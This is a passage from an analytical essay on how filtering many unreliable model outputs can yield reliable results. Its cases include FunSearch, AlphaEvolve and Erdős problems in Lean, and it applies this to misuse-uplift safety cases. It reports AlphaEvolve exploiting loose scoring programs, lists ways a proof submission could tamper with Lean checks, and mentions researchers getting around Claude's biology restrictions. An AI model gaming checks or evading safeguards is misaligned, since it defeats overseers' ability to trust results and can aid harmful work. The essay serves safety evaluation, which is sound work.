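3. The scoring program runs each version, discards those that break the rules and scores the rest.
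4. The highest-scoring versions become examples in later prompts, and the loop returns to step 2.

An automated system can succeed even if almost all of its proposals fail. If the scoring program never makes a mistake, the average cost of a correct answer is the cost of generating and scoring one proposal, divided by the per-attempt accuracy $p$. For example, if each proposal costs a twentieth of a cent to generate and score, and one in a million succeeds, a success costs $500 on average. An expert who spent 15 minutes reading each of those million proposals would need 250,000 hours.

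Feeding the best proposals back also raises $p$ during the search. Suppose a record requires five successive improvements, and the model makes the next one in one proposal out of 1,000. A loop that keeps each improvement needs about 5,000 proposals. Without the loop, all five improvements would have to appear in the same proposal, which might happen once in $10^{15}$ tries. But the loop only helps if the score rises with each improvement. A score that stays at zero until the answer is complete doesn't show which proposals to keep.

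### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early system of this kind. One problem it worked on comes from the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three versions. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A *cap set* is a collection of cards with no such trio, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be when the cards have more features.

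With eight features there are 6,561 possible cards. The largest known cap set contained 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512, according to slides by its lead author, Romera-Paredes (2024). Any two cards determine the third card that would complete a set, so a computer can check a collection of 512 in well under a second by going through its 130,816 pairs. Trying every possible collection is impossible because there are about $10^{1975}$.

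The model wrote short programs that ranked the cards, and a fixed piece of code went down each ranking and added every card that did not complete a set. Every finished collection was therefore valid, and its size was the program's score. Romera-Paredes told Scientific American that some of the model's programs could not run, but another program quickly threw those away.

According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. The supplement also describes a related problem with a known target size of 3,003, which FunSearch reached in two of five runs after generating about two million programs. When the researchers sent the original prompt every time instead of feeding the best programs back, none of the five runs succeeded. When they replaced the model with random changes to the programs, every run was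 still at least 240 short of the target after more than 50 million programs.

The researchers estimated that generating and scoring two million programs on rented computers would cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent each. This estimate assumes the use of StarCoder, a free model that never reached the target in its five runs but did improve on an earlier record.

Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted and its contribution to mathematics "not unusually great". That may be fair, but FunSearch's model still produced a record-setting result that anyone with a computer can confirm, even though its proposals almost never set records.

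### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of code and can spend hours testing each version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of model outputs where FunSearch used millions. They attribute some of its advantage to stronger models and to prompts with more context.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969 takes 49. Multiplying out the algebra confirms that AlphaEvolve's method is correct. On more than 50 other problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

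A group of mathematicians that included Terence Tao then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of the areas, got comparable results in a day or two.

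AlphaEvolve tested more candidates than the number of model outputs suggests. For most of the problems, the model wrote programs that searched for a solution. Each program could try millions of candidates within a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds.

A weaker model was sometimes better value. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much. Beating the published record with the cheap model cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate solutions. Adding some calls to cheap models sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones, possibly because the cheap models' ideas were worse but more varied.

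The search's success also depended on how candidates were scored. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch would give no credit to an arrangement with a tiny gap. Georgiev and colleagues instead scored the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. Wei lists this kind of continuous reward among the things that make an answer easy to check.

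### How a search exploits loose scoring rules

Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. Some flaws arose because the program checked a rule at a limited number of points when the rule had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a curve must never fall below zero, and the scoring program measures its height in 1,000 places. A curve that dips below zero between those places can score higher than any curve that obeys the rule. Other flaws came from using cheap, unreliable language models as part of the scoring.

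A rare mistake that earns a high score is a problem in any large batch of attempts. It is a bigger problem in a loop, which uses the mistake as an example for later proposals. The false acceptance rate $f$ then rises during the search, which lowers the precision ceiling. Measuring $f$ on early proposals would not reveal the rise.

Even a very precise test can have a loophole. HorizonMath, a benchmark of unsolved problems, accepts some formulas if their value matches a reference number to many digits. A model could pass by simply writing down that number, so the benchmark uses an AI judge to reject such answers (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

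Writing a good scoring program can take a lot of skill. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but one of them, Adam Zsolt Wagner, had helped develop AlphaEvolve, and most of their problems already came with a quantity to maximise or minimise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the mathematician is likewise responsible for making sure that the score reflects the intended mathematics.

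Expert advice in the prompt helped too. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, they asked it for the smallest possible set of points with a certain property, and its sets were clearly larger than the best known ones. They then told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it. It improved immediately and eventually found several sets of about that size.

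### Erdős problems with human reviewers

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof that something is always true, and there is no simple score for whether a written proof is correct. Google DeepMind faced this difficulty with the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks which are still open.

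In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used DeepMind's Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. An AI checker read the proposed solutions, and human experts reviewed those that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the AI checker | 212 |
| Solutions that experts graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
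| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

More than two thirds of the graded solutions were wrong, even though the AI checker had accepted all of them. Another 50 correctly answered the question as worded, but not the one Erdős meant. The experts graded about 15 solutions for each one that settled a problem and 40 for each one that seemed new. The AI checker still spared them up to 70% of the reading.

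The other eight problems already had solutions in the mathematical literature. Checking for this can be as difficult as checking a proof, because the earlier solution may be in an obscure paper or use different terms. Within a week of first posting their results, Feng and colleagues reclassified one more solution as a rediscovery, leaving five new ones. They also warn that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone realising. They conclude that these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were hard.

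In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated them into Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new, and some of the problems were not really open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that Erdős problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

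### Proofs that a program can check

A proof in Lean consists of statements precise enough for a computer to check. A small core program, the *kernel*, confirms that each one follows from the rules of logic and a few basic assumptions. The kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, however long, so a user can let a model make thousands of attempts and still trust a proof that passes.

Someone still has to make sure the model proved the right statement and did not tamper with the check. A submission could redefine a term to make the problem trivial, assume the conclusion, or switch off the kernel's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against these tricks with a program called Comparator. It requires the original statement word for word, allows only Lean's three standard assumptions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The model works in a separate environment and cannot change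 the verdict.

Ambiguous wording can make it unclear whether a system has solved a problem, even when nobody cheats. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier system that tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean and settled nine, which belonged to seven problems. It unambiguously solved only four of those problems. One of the others, problem 741, uses the word "density", which has several meanings in mathematics. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

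Human readers can be more flexible. In the second round of First Proof, a test based on unpublished research problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 written proofs, with two or three experts reading each one. They could mark a flawed proof as needing minor revisions, so nearly correct proofs received some credit. But experts would have to repeat this work for every new AI system.

Lean rejects proofs that are almost correct, but it can also keep out correct ideas. A model may find a valid argument and fail to express it in Lean, often because the argument depends on standard results that nobody has added to Lean's library. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, used an AI system to translate one proof into Lean, but the system could not translate their proofs for a harder version of the same problem, so they had to check those by hand.

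### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which the research group Epoch AI released in September 2026, uses Lean to test models on harder Erdős problems. Bloom chose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting from 652 open ones. The benchmark states them as 68 conjectures that a model must prove or disprove. A human solution to any of the problems would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

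A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the benchmark's 68 problems, and four other leading models settled none. Running Astra on all 68 cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per success. Comparator checked every submission, so nobody had to read 66 failed proofs to find the two that worked.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000.

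| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Erdős problem 74 | 6 of 6 |
| Erdős problem 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Erdős problem 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Erdős problem 548 | 1 of 3 |
| Erdős problem 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures, with two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns lists of numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. One of its two disproofs came during the benchmark run but cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it in the official score.

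A single attempt can easily fail on a problem that a model is able to solve, as Problems 548 and 571 show. Most of the 56 unsolved conjectures must have been harder, because if each of the 172 attempts had had a one in three chance of success, dozens would have succeeded.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) web page. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month.

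### Software flaws

Software security is one of the few fields with potential for serious harm in which a program can often confirm a finding. If someone claims that a certain input crashes a program, a computer can test the claim by running the program on that input. The test is quick and takes little computing power, and it works no matter how unreliable the source of the claim is.

Finding faults is easier to automate than deciding which ones are serious, because a crash is not necessarily a security problem. Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Most were real bugs, but the maintainers confirmed only five as vulnerabilities, and it took people who knew the software to decide which ones mattered. Heelan's test with o3 also relied on a person to recognise the real flaw among the false reports.

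### How far the analogy with misuse goes

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve show that someone can get dependable results from a model whose proposals nearly always fail. A low success rate per proposal, $p$, is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe. But both systems had an easy and mostly reliable way to score proposals, and someone planning to cause harm may not have one.

Many harmful projects would require physical tests. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks involving manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. If each test took a week, 2,000 tests would take 38 years one at a time, or 40 weeks with 50 running at once. A user would therefore need to reject most candidates before testing them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve provide no evidence that people can do this, because in both systems a program did all the filtering.

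A computer simulation could sometimes replace the physical test, but a search can find candidates that score well only because of errors in the simulation, just as it can with loose scoring rules. Suppose an engineer uses a simulation to search for better battery materials, and the simulation overestimates the performance of certain compounds. The more candidates the engineer tries, the more likely the top scorers are to be those compounds. The engineer would discover the mistake only after building some batteries.

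Mathematicians can also fail in private, losing only computing time. A failed experiment may use up materials that are hard to replace, and a failed attack on a computer system may alert its owner. The analogy is closest when people can test candidates on their own computers, as they can when looking for flaws in software they have a copy of.

The user must also be able to build the scorer or find an existing one. Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues succeeded in areas they did not specialise in, but they were professional mathematicians and could tell a real solution from an exploit. Models can help build a scorer. Epoch AI used an automated process to write 18 of its 68 conjectures in Lean, but Bloom then checked that each one matched the original problem, which a beginner could not have done.

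Better models may make slow tests less of an obstacle, because they need fewer attempts. If each test takes a week and tests are run one at a time, a model that is right once in 2,000 attempts needs 38 years on average to produce a success. A model that is right once in 20 attempts is still wrong 95% of the time, but it needs only 20 weeks on average.

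## What low accuracy does and does not show about a model

A model that is right once in 20 attempts scores about 5% on a test, and a developer might cite that score as evidence that the model is safe to release. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is right in few attempts on tasks like the harmful one.
2. A user gets no more reliable help from the model than a single attempt gives.
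3. So the model gives no appreciable uplift.

People who argue this way rarely state the second line, which I'll call the *single-attempt premise*. Filtering can make it false. A user who collects many answers and rejects most of the wrong ones can end up with an answer far more reliable than a single attempt. In that case the conclusion doesn't follow, even though the low score is accurate.

The premise is true for users who ask once and believe the answer, and for users whose checks are no better than chance. Because it depends on the user as well as the model, a benchmark without users can't establish it.

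The conclusion also depends on an assumption about how much unreliable help matters. If a thousand people each ask a dangerous question once, and the model is right 8% of the time, about 80 get a correct answer without any filtering. Whether that is "appreciable" depends on how much harm each could do and how many would have found the answer anyway.

### How safety cases allow for users

The main published templates for inability arguments don't state the single-attempt premise, and all of them make some allowance for human users. But a developer relies on that premise whenever it treats the score of a model working alone as a measure of what people could do with the model.

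The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, includes the claim that the system "would not uplift threat actors using conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting" (quoted in Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). That claim covers a skilled attacker who generates a hundred answers and keeps one. The evidence for it can be much narrower, such as the model scoring no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of hacking puzzles.

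Suppose a non-expert solves 10 puzzles out of 100, an apprentice solves 30, and the model solves 25 with one attempt at each puzzle but 35 with five. A non-expert who lets the model try each puzzle five times can beat the apprentice, and needs no skill to recognise a success, because finding the hidden string shows that an attempt has worked. A developer who looked only at the single-attempt score would wrongly conclude that the model can't raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

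Goemans and colleagues allow for this: developers can test the model alone, with hints from an evaluator, or in experiments with human users. They also concede that an inability case is less credible without reliable data from such experiments, and that volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

The template causes more trouble where it asks developers to examine at least the "easiest" scenarios, such as a technical non-expert looking for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. As the AI Security Institute summarises the reasoning, a system that can't do the easiest risky things very probably can't do harder ones. That is sensible for a model working alone. But when people use the model, it may fail to help a beginner and still help a specialist, because the beginner may believe its mistakes while the specialist rejects them.

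The template defines uplift as a rise to a higher level of skill, so an expert who works ten times as fast at the same level would not count. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a way to count larger or more frequent attacks.

Clymer and colleagues illustrate their version with a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to make a bioweapon. Their example of a stand-in test is whether the model gets more than 50% on a set of related questions, so a model that gets 49% would count as unable to help. This is only an illustration, and they add two protections. The testers must be roughly as good as real users at finding ways to cause harm, which could include sorting through many outputs. Developers should also show a margin of safety by showing that the model fails easier versions of the task.

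Google DeepMind's approach comes closest to dealing with the problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat poor scores on stand-in tasks as evidence that a model can't cause severe harm through misuse. But they recommend trials with human users when other tests don't show how helpful the model would be to different attackers. They also want testers to put in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, including extra computation, which could allow many attempts. They say it is still an open question how much effort is enough.

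Uncertainty about users can greatly weaken an otherwise strong case. Barrett and colleagues took a small part of the cyber template, with seven components that must all hold, and calculated that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each. If one of the seven were the single-attempt premise and the developer were only 80% sure of it, confidence in the whole would be about 77%, even with 99.3% confidence in the other six.

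### Four conditions for uplift

A model that is usually wrong gives a user uplift through filtering if four conditions hold:

1. Correct or repairable answers occur on the questions that matter.
2. The user can recognise them.
3. Checking costs less than working without the model.
4. The user would not have succeeded as easily alone.

A model's average score is a poor guide to whether it can answer the questions a user needs help with. Suppose someone designing a boat can look up everything except how to shape the keel. A model that answers only 2% of boat-building questions may be very useful to them if it sometimes gets the keel right, while one that answers 40% but never gets the keel right is no help.

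Recognising a good answer depends on the user's tools and contacts as well as their knowledge. The boat builder may not understand hydrodynamics but may have a simulator that does the calculations, or a friend who designs yachts.

As good answers become rarer, users have to check more answers to find one, which can eventually take longer than doing the work alone. A user who could never do the work alone can still benefit if they have the time and resources to do the checks.

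"Alone" means without the model but with everything else the user could consult. Anthropic argues that tests should compare a model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. In its controlled trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical bioweapons project. Some had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. A right answer adds nothing if a search engine would have supplied it in a minute, or if the project remains stuck elsewhere, as when the boat builder has a good keel design but can't weld.

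To rule out uplift, a developer has to show that at least one condition fails for each kind of user who might cause harm. Which condition fails can differ between users. For example, a beginner may be unable to recognise a right answer, while a leading specialist may not need it.

### One model and three users

Suppose a model has $p = 0.08$ on a question, the rate at which o3 found the known flaw in Heelan's first test. The amateur in the table accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The expert accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The third user is the same expert with a second check that has the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first check's.

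| User | $t$ | $f$ | $t/f$ | Precision | Answers read per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 11% | 2 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 61% | 8 |
| Expert with a second check | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 324 | 97% | 15 |

Each of the expert's checks that an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is right by 18, so an answer accepted after two checks is right about 28 times for each time it is wrong.

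The single-attempt premise is nearly true for the amateur, who goes from 8% to 11%, but badly wrong for the expert. The second check can be slow because the expert runs it on fewer than two of the 15 answers.

The amateur's figures are close to what Recchia and colleagues' data imply for people questioning GPT-3.5. When those people accepted an answer, the odds that it was correct rose by a factor of about 1.3. The expert's figures are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the expert accepted 20% of wrong answers instead of 5%, only 28% of the answers they accepted would be correct.

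The amateur could try to make up for poor judgement with more checks, but matching a single reading by the expert would take nine independent checks, which together would reject 96% of the right answers. A good test works far better. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, using it alone gives a precision of 89%.

The calculation also assumes that the model has an 8% chance of answering this particular question correctly. If 8% is an average, and the model has a 16% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, the expert with one check is right on at most 39% of all the questions.

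With these figures, the margin of safety would have to be very wide. If a model were just under the 50% line in the example from Clymer and colleagues, with $p = 0.49$, a single check would give the expert a precision of 95%. To keep the expert's precision below 10%, $p$ would have to be below about 0.6%. At that rate, the expert would have to read for about 45 hours to accept one right answer, so the reading time would probably stop the search before the low precision did.

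Deliberately making a model less accurate would protect against amateurs more than against experts who can check its answers. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, suggests in a summary of research on novices that plausible but wrong answers to high-risk questions may deter misuse better than refusals, which users can easily notice and work around. Suppose this cuts $p$ from 0.8 to 0.08. The amateur's precision falls from 85% to 11%, but the precision of the expert with two checks falls only from almost 100% to 97%. The expert has to read more answers and may eventually realize that the model is giving wrong answers on purpose. If the model gave a wrong answer every time, filtering could not help either of them.

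### Whether people who can check an answer need it

The *paradox of uplift* is the objection that experts who know a subject well enough to get reliable answers from a model may not need it, while amateurs who need it can't tell when it is right. If this were true of everyone, a model that is usually wrong would help nobody.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that skilled attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to work hard to get help from a model that isn't much more capable than they are. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for models that save enough money or automate attacks on a large scale, including models that perform below human level.

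The paradox depends on the assumption that anyone who can recognise an answer could have produced it, which is often false. Heelan confirmed a flaw he had missed in code he knew well, and the curl team confirmed many problems on Rogers's list that its own tools had missed.

Experts also need answers outside their own field. An engine mechanic who starts repairing electric cars knows how to isolate a fault and recognize a measurement that makes no sense, but may never have worked on a high-voltage battery. The mechanic will check answers about batteries less well than those about engines, but much better than most car owners would. Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues similarly used AlphaEvolve to get results in areas of mathematics where they were not specialists.

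A model also provides uplift when it saves time. Someone who could do a task alone in 40 hours but does it in 10 with a model's help can finish four such tasks in the same period, or attempt a project that would otherwise have taken too long. A malicious user could use the saved time to make more attempts.

To see who gains, suppose three people need the answer to the same question from a model with $p = 0.08$, and each takes 15 minutes to read an answer.

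- The specialist could find the answer alone in two hours. Reading enough answers to accept a right one takes about three and a half hours, so using the model wastes time.
- Someone from a neighbouring field would need 40 hours alone. This person accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and needs five hours to discover that an accepted answer is wrong. Reading and following false leads takes about 16 hours in total, a saving of 24.
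- The amateur could never find the answer alone, and an answer the amateur accepts is still wrong 89% of the time.

The objection is right about the specialist and mostly right about the amateur. It is wrong about people with intermediate knowledge, who can reject most wrong answers but can't quickly find the right one themselves. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's 2024 biology study was too small to test the pattern.

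The objection also holds for tasks where checking the answer means redoing the work, such as adding up receipts. It holds too when something other than knowledge stops a person, for example if they know what to do but can't get the equipment.

### Whether experts or novices matter more

If skill at checking answers determines who benefits from an unreliable model, experts will get useful help before novices do. A developer who waits until novices succeed in a trial may therefore release several models that already help experts. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind give "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" as an example of a capability threshold, and the cyber template also starts with a non-expert. Tests of this kind could miss the earlier stage, when a model helps experts but not novices.

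Past attacks also suggest that experts deserve attention. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Trained scientists also worked on the weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect's biological attacks failed, so even these scientists may have had gaps that a model could fill.

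Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says that AI amplifies existing expertise when researchers use it to look for dangerous genetic changes. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, quotes her and reports that experts are more immediately worried about organisations that already have the resources to develop weapons. It also describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some of them found ways around the model's restrictions. These researchers were not beginners. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't show that anyone meant harm.

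The case for worrying about novices is their number. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that many malicious but otherwise average people could gain an easy way to kill millions. He also warns that people who already have expertise could cause even greater destruction.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how much the risk of an epidemic could rise if AI enabled more people to make a pathogen. In one scenario, AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.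 The estimate combines historical cases with expert judgement, and it assumes that AI has these effects rather than showing that it does.

A calculation shows how the model's accuracy affects the comparison. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them with a doctorate in biology, and one person in a million would attempt some destructive project. That gives about 300 would-be attackers among the general public and 0.2 among the biologists. The project requires right answers to ten questions, and one wrong answer ruins it. Members of the public filter the model's answers as the amateur in the table above does, and the biologists filter them as the expert with a second check does.

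| Model's accuracy on each question | Amateur gets all ten right | Expert with a second check gets all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.08$ | Less than one in a billion | 71% |
| $p = 0.9$ | 47% | Almost 100% |

At $p = 0.08$, the amateurs pose almost no threat even though they outnumber the experts 1,500 to one. At $p = 0.9$, about 140 of the 300 amateurs would get all ten answers right, while the expected number of successful experts is still 0.2. The expected number of successful amateurs overtakes that of experts when $p$ reaches about 0.4.

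The length of the project also matters. If it required right answers to three questions or fewer, the amateurs would be the larger threat even at $p = 0.08$. The calculation also treats knowledge as the only obstacle, so it overstates the amateurs' chances, since they may get the right answer and then carry it out badly. And it does not subtract the experts who would have succeeded without the model, so it overstates how much the model adds to the threat from experts.

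The expert-first approach is therefore better when the model is usually wrong and the project is long, and concern about novices becomes more important as accuracy rises. Both approaches should also cover the people in between, such as science graduates, who far outnumber specialists and can probably check answers better than the general public.

### When low accuracy is good evidence of safety

Low accuracy is good evidence that a model is too weak to help a skilled user if the model solves almost no problems even with many attempts and its wrong answers aren't close enough to repair. Filtering can't find a right answer that the model never produces. GPT-5's repeated failures on ten FrontierMath problems were therefore much more convincing than a single failure would have been.

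Even then, the testers may not have seen the best the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at only 5% of the tasks in one category. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it succeeded at 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

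This is true if the standard is strict proof, but to assess the risk of misuse, testers only need to get at least as much out of the model as attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think testers can probably outperform amateurs who lack resources, though perhaps not a government. Near-zero coverage after a serious effort is therefore strong evidence that amateurs could get little from the model, but weaker evidence that a government could get little from it.

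A low score is also reassuring if users have no practical way to check the model's answers, as when the only real test of a bridge design is to build the bridge. But the developer has to rule out easier checks, such as a simulation or an experienced engineer's opinion.

Low accuracy also protects against misuse when a wrong answer does damage before the user notices it. Someone who can try again after every failure will eventually succeed, however poor their judgement, as long as right answers keep appearing and the result of each trial is clear. But if each failed trial has a one in five chance of ending the project, perhaps because it uses up the money or alerts the police, the amateur in the table succeeds 38% of the time and the expert with a single check 89%. If any failure ends the project, those figures fall to 11% and 61%. Low accuracy does not protect other people from the failed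 trials themselves, which can still injure someone.

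## How evaluations can account for a user who filters

Suppose a developer gives a model 20 attempts at each of 100 questions and reports an average score of 8%. The individual results might show that the model has a 20% chance of solving each of 40 questions on a given attempt and no chance of solving the other 60. The table shows what different users would get if they read up to 20 answers to each question and took the first one that seemed right. The novice accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while the expert accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

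| User | Ends up with a right answer | Ends up with a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the first answer | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| Novice | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Expert | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Perfect checker | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The average score gives only the first row. To work out the other rows, a reader needs to know the success rate on each question, the number of attempts, and how well the users tell right answers from wrong ones. Wrong acceptances also matter, since the expert accepts a wrong answer to 46 questions, mostly ones the model can't solve.

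### What to report besides the average

Success rates for each question are the easiest results to add to an evaluation report, because testers who run every question several times already have them. Anyone can then estimate coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, for any number of attempts up to the number the testers made.

A realistic number of attempts depends on how long each check takes. At 15 minutes per answer, a person can check 160 answers in a 40-hour week. When a program scores the answers and the user takes the highest-scoring one, a few attempts are often enough. In the 185 sets of scored answers that Sarkar and Baichoo studied, the typical curve of accuracy against attempts came within about three percentage points of its best value by ten attempts. They also note that testers who want this curve need to mark only the answers that beat every earlier score.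 That is about five of every 64 answers to a question on average, which could save specialists a lot of marking.

Testers can read failed runs to learn how close the model came to succeeding. In its guidelines on getting the best performance out of a model, METR (2024) asks testers to read every run that fell short of full marks and describe why it failed. Testers could also estimate how long a competent person would need to finish the job. Under the guidelines, testers should either correct failures that have an easy general fix or count them as successes. These include refusals, software bugs and answers that the model submitted without checking. Mistakes in technical reasoning still count as failures, although an expert user could repair some of them.

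METR treats large differences between runs as a possible sign that something is wrong with the task. Its example is an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. The average is 3.3, but a user who recognises the best attempt gets a 9. Testers should therefore publish the spread of scores once they have ruled out a fault in the task.

The guidelines tell testers to use the best-performing version of the model and its tools, but they don't cover choosing among several attempts at one task. METR's example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities averages repeated runs. METR (2024) designed it for AI systems that could do serious harm without a person's help, and warns that it would miss the risk from a model that gives people technical advice. A developer worried about such advice should report coverage alongside any average.

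### How many failed attempts are enough

If a model fails a question $n$ times and never succeeds, its success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that testers can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce $n$ failures in a row 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 100 failures, this gives $p \approx 3\%$. A user who makes 50 attempts at that rate has a 78% chance of getting at least one right answer. In general, after $n$ failures in testing, coverage at $k$ attempts could be as high as

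$$1 - 0.05^{\,k/n}.$$

| Failures in testing, with no success | Highest coverage at 50 attempts that testers can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 500 | 26% |
| 2,900 | 5% |

To keep this figure down to 5%, testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the user would make, or 2,900 attempts for a user who would make 50. GPT-6 Astra's attempts on the security benchmark CWE-bench cost $3.87 each on average, so 2,900 of them would cost about $11,000 per task. Astra's attempts at the Erdős conjectures cost roughly $300 each, which would bring the total to almost $900,000.

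Spreading the attempts over several tasks gives a tighter limit on the average success rate, but not on the rate for each task. If a model fails 100 times at each of ten tasks, its average success rate is at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But it could still have a 3% chance of success on one task and none on the rest. The average would then understate the risk from a malicious user who needs that one task.

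Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The paper is about tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs, but the same calculation applies to failures at a dangerous task. It compares a higher rate, $p_u$, with a lower one, $p_s$. After $n$ trials without an event, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

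$$\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Suppose someone thinks a model's success rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After 520 failures, the number of prompts in the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same 520 failures lower the probability only to 44%. Changing the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 failures in the first case and 4,602 in the second.

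The derivation is correct, but the number of failures required depends on the rates chosen. Kaur sets the lower rate at half the higher one, on the grounds that developers most often claim to have halved a risk. A developer arguing inability claims instead that the model practically never succeeds. With $p_s = 0$, about half as many failures are enough, so testing a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,302.

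Kaur also concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results are evidence of safety in this case. A 1% rate predicts about five harmful outputs and the lower rate it is compared with predicts between two and three, so seeing just one favours the lower rate.

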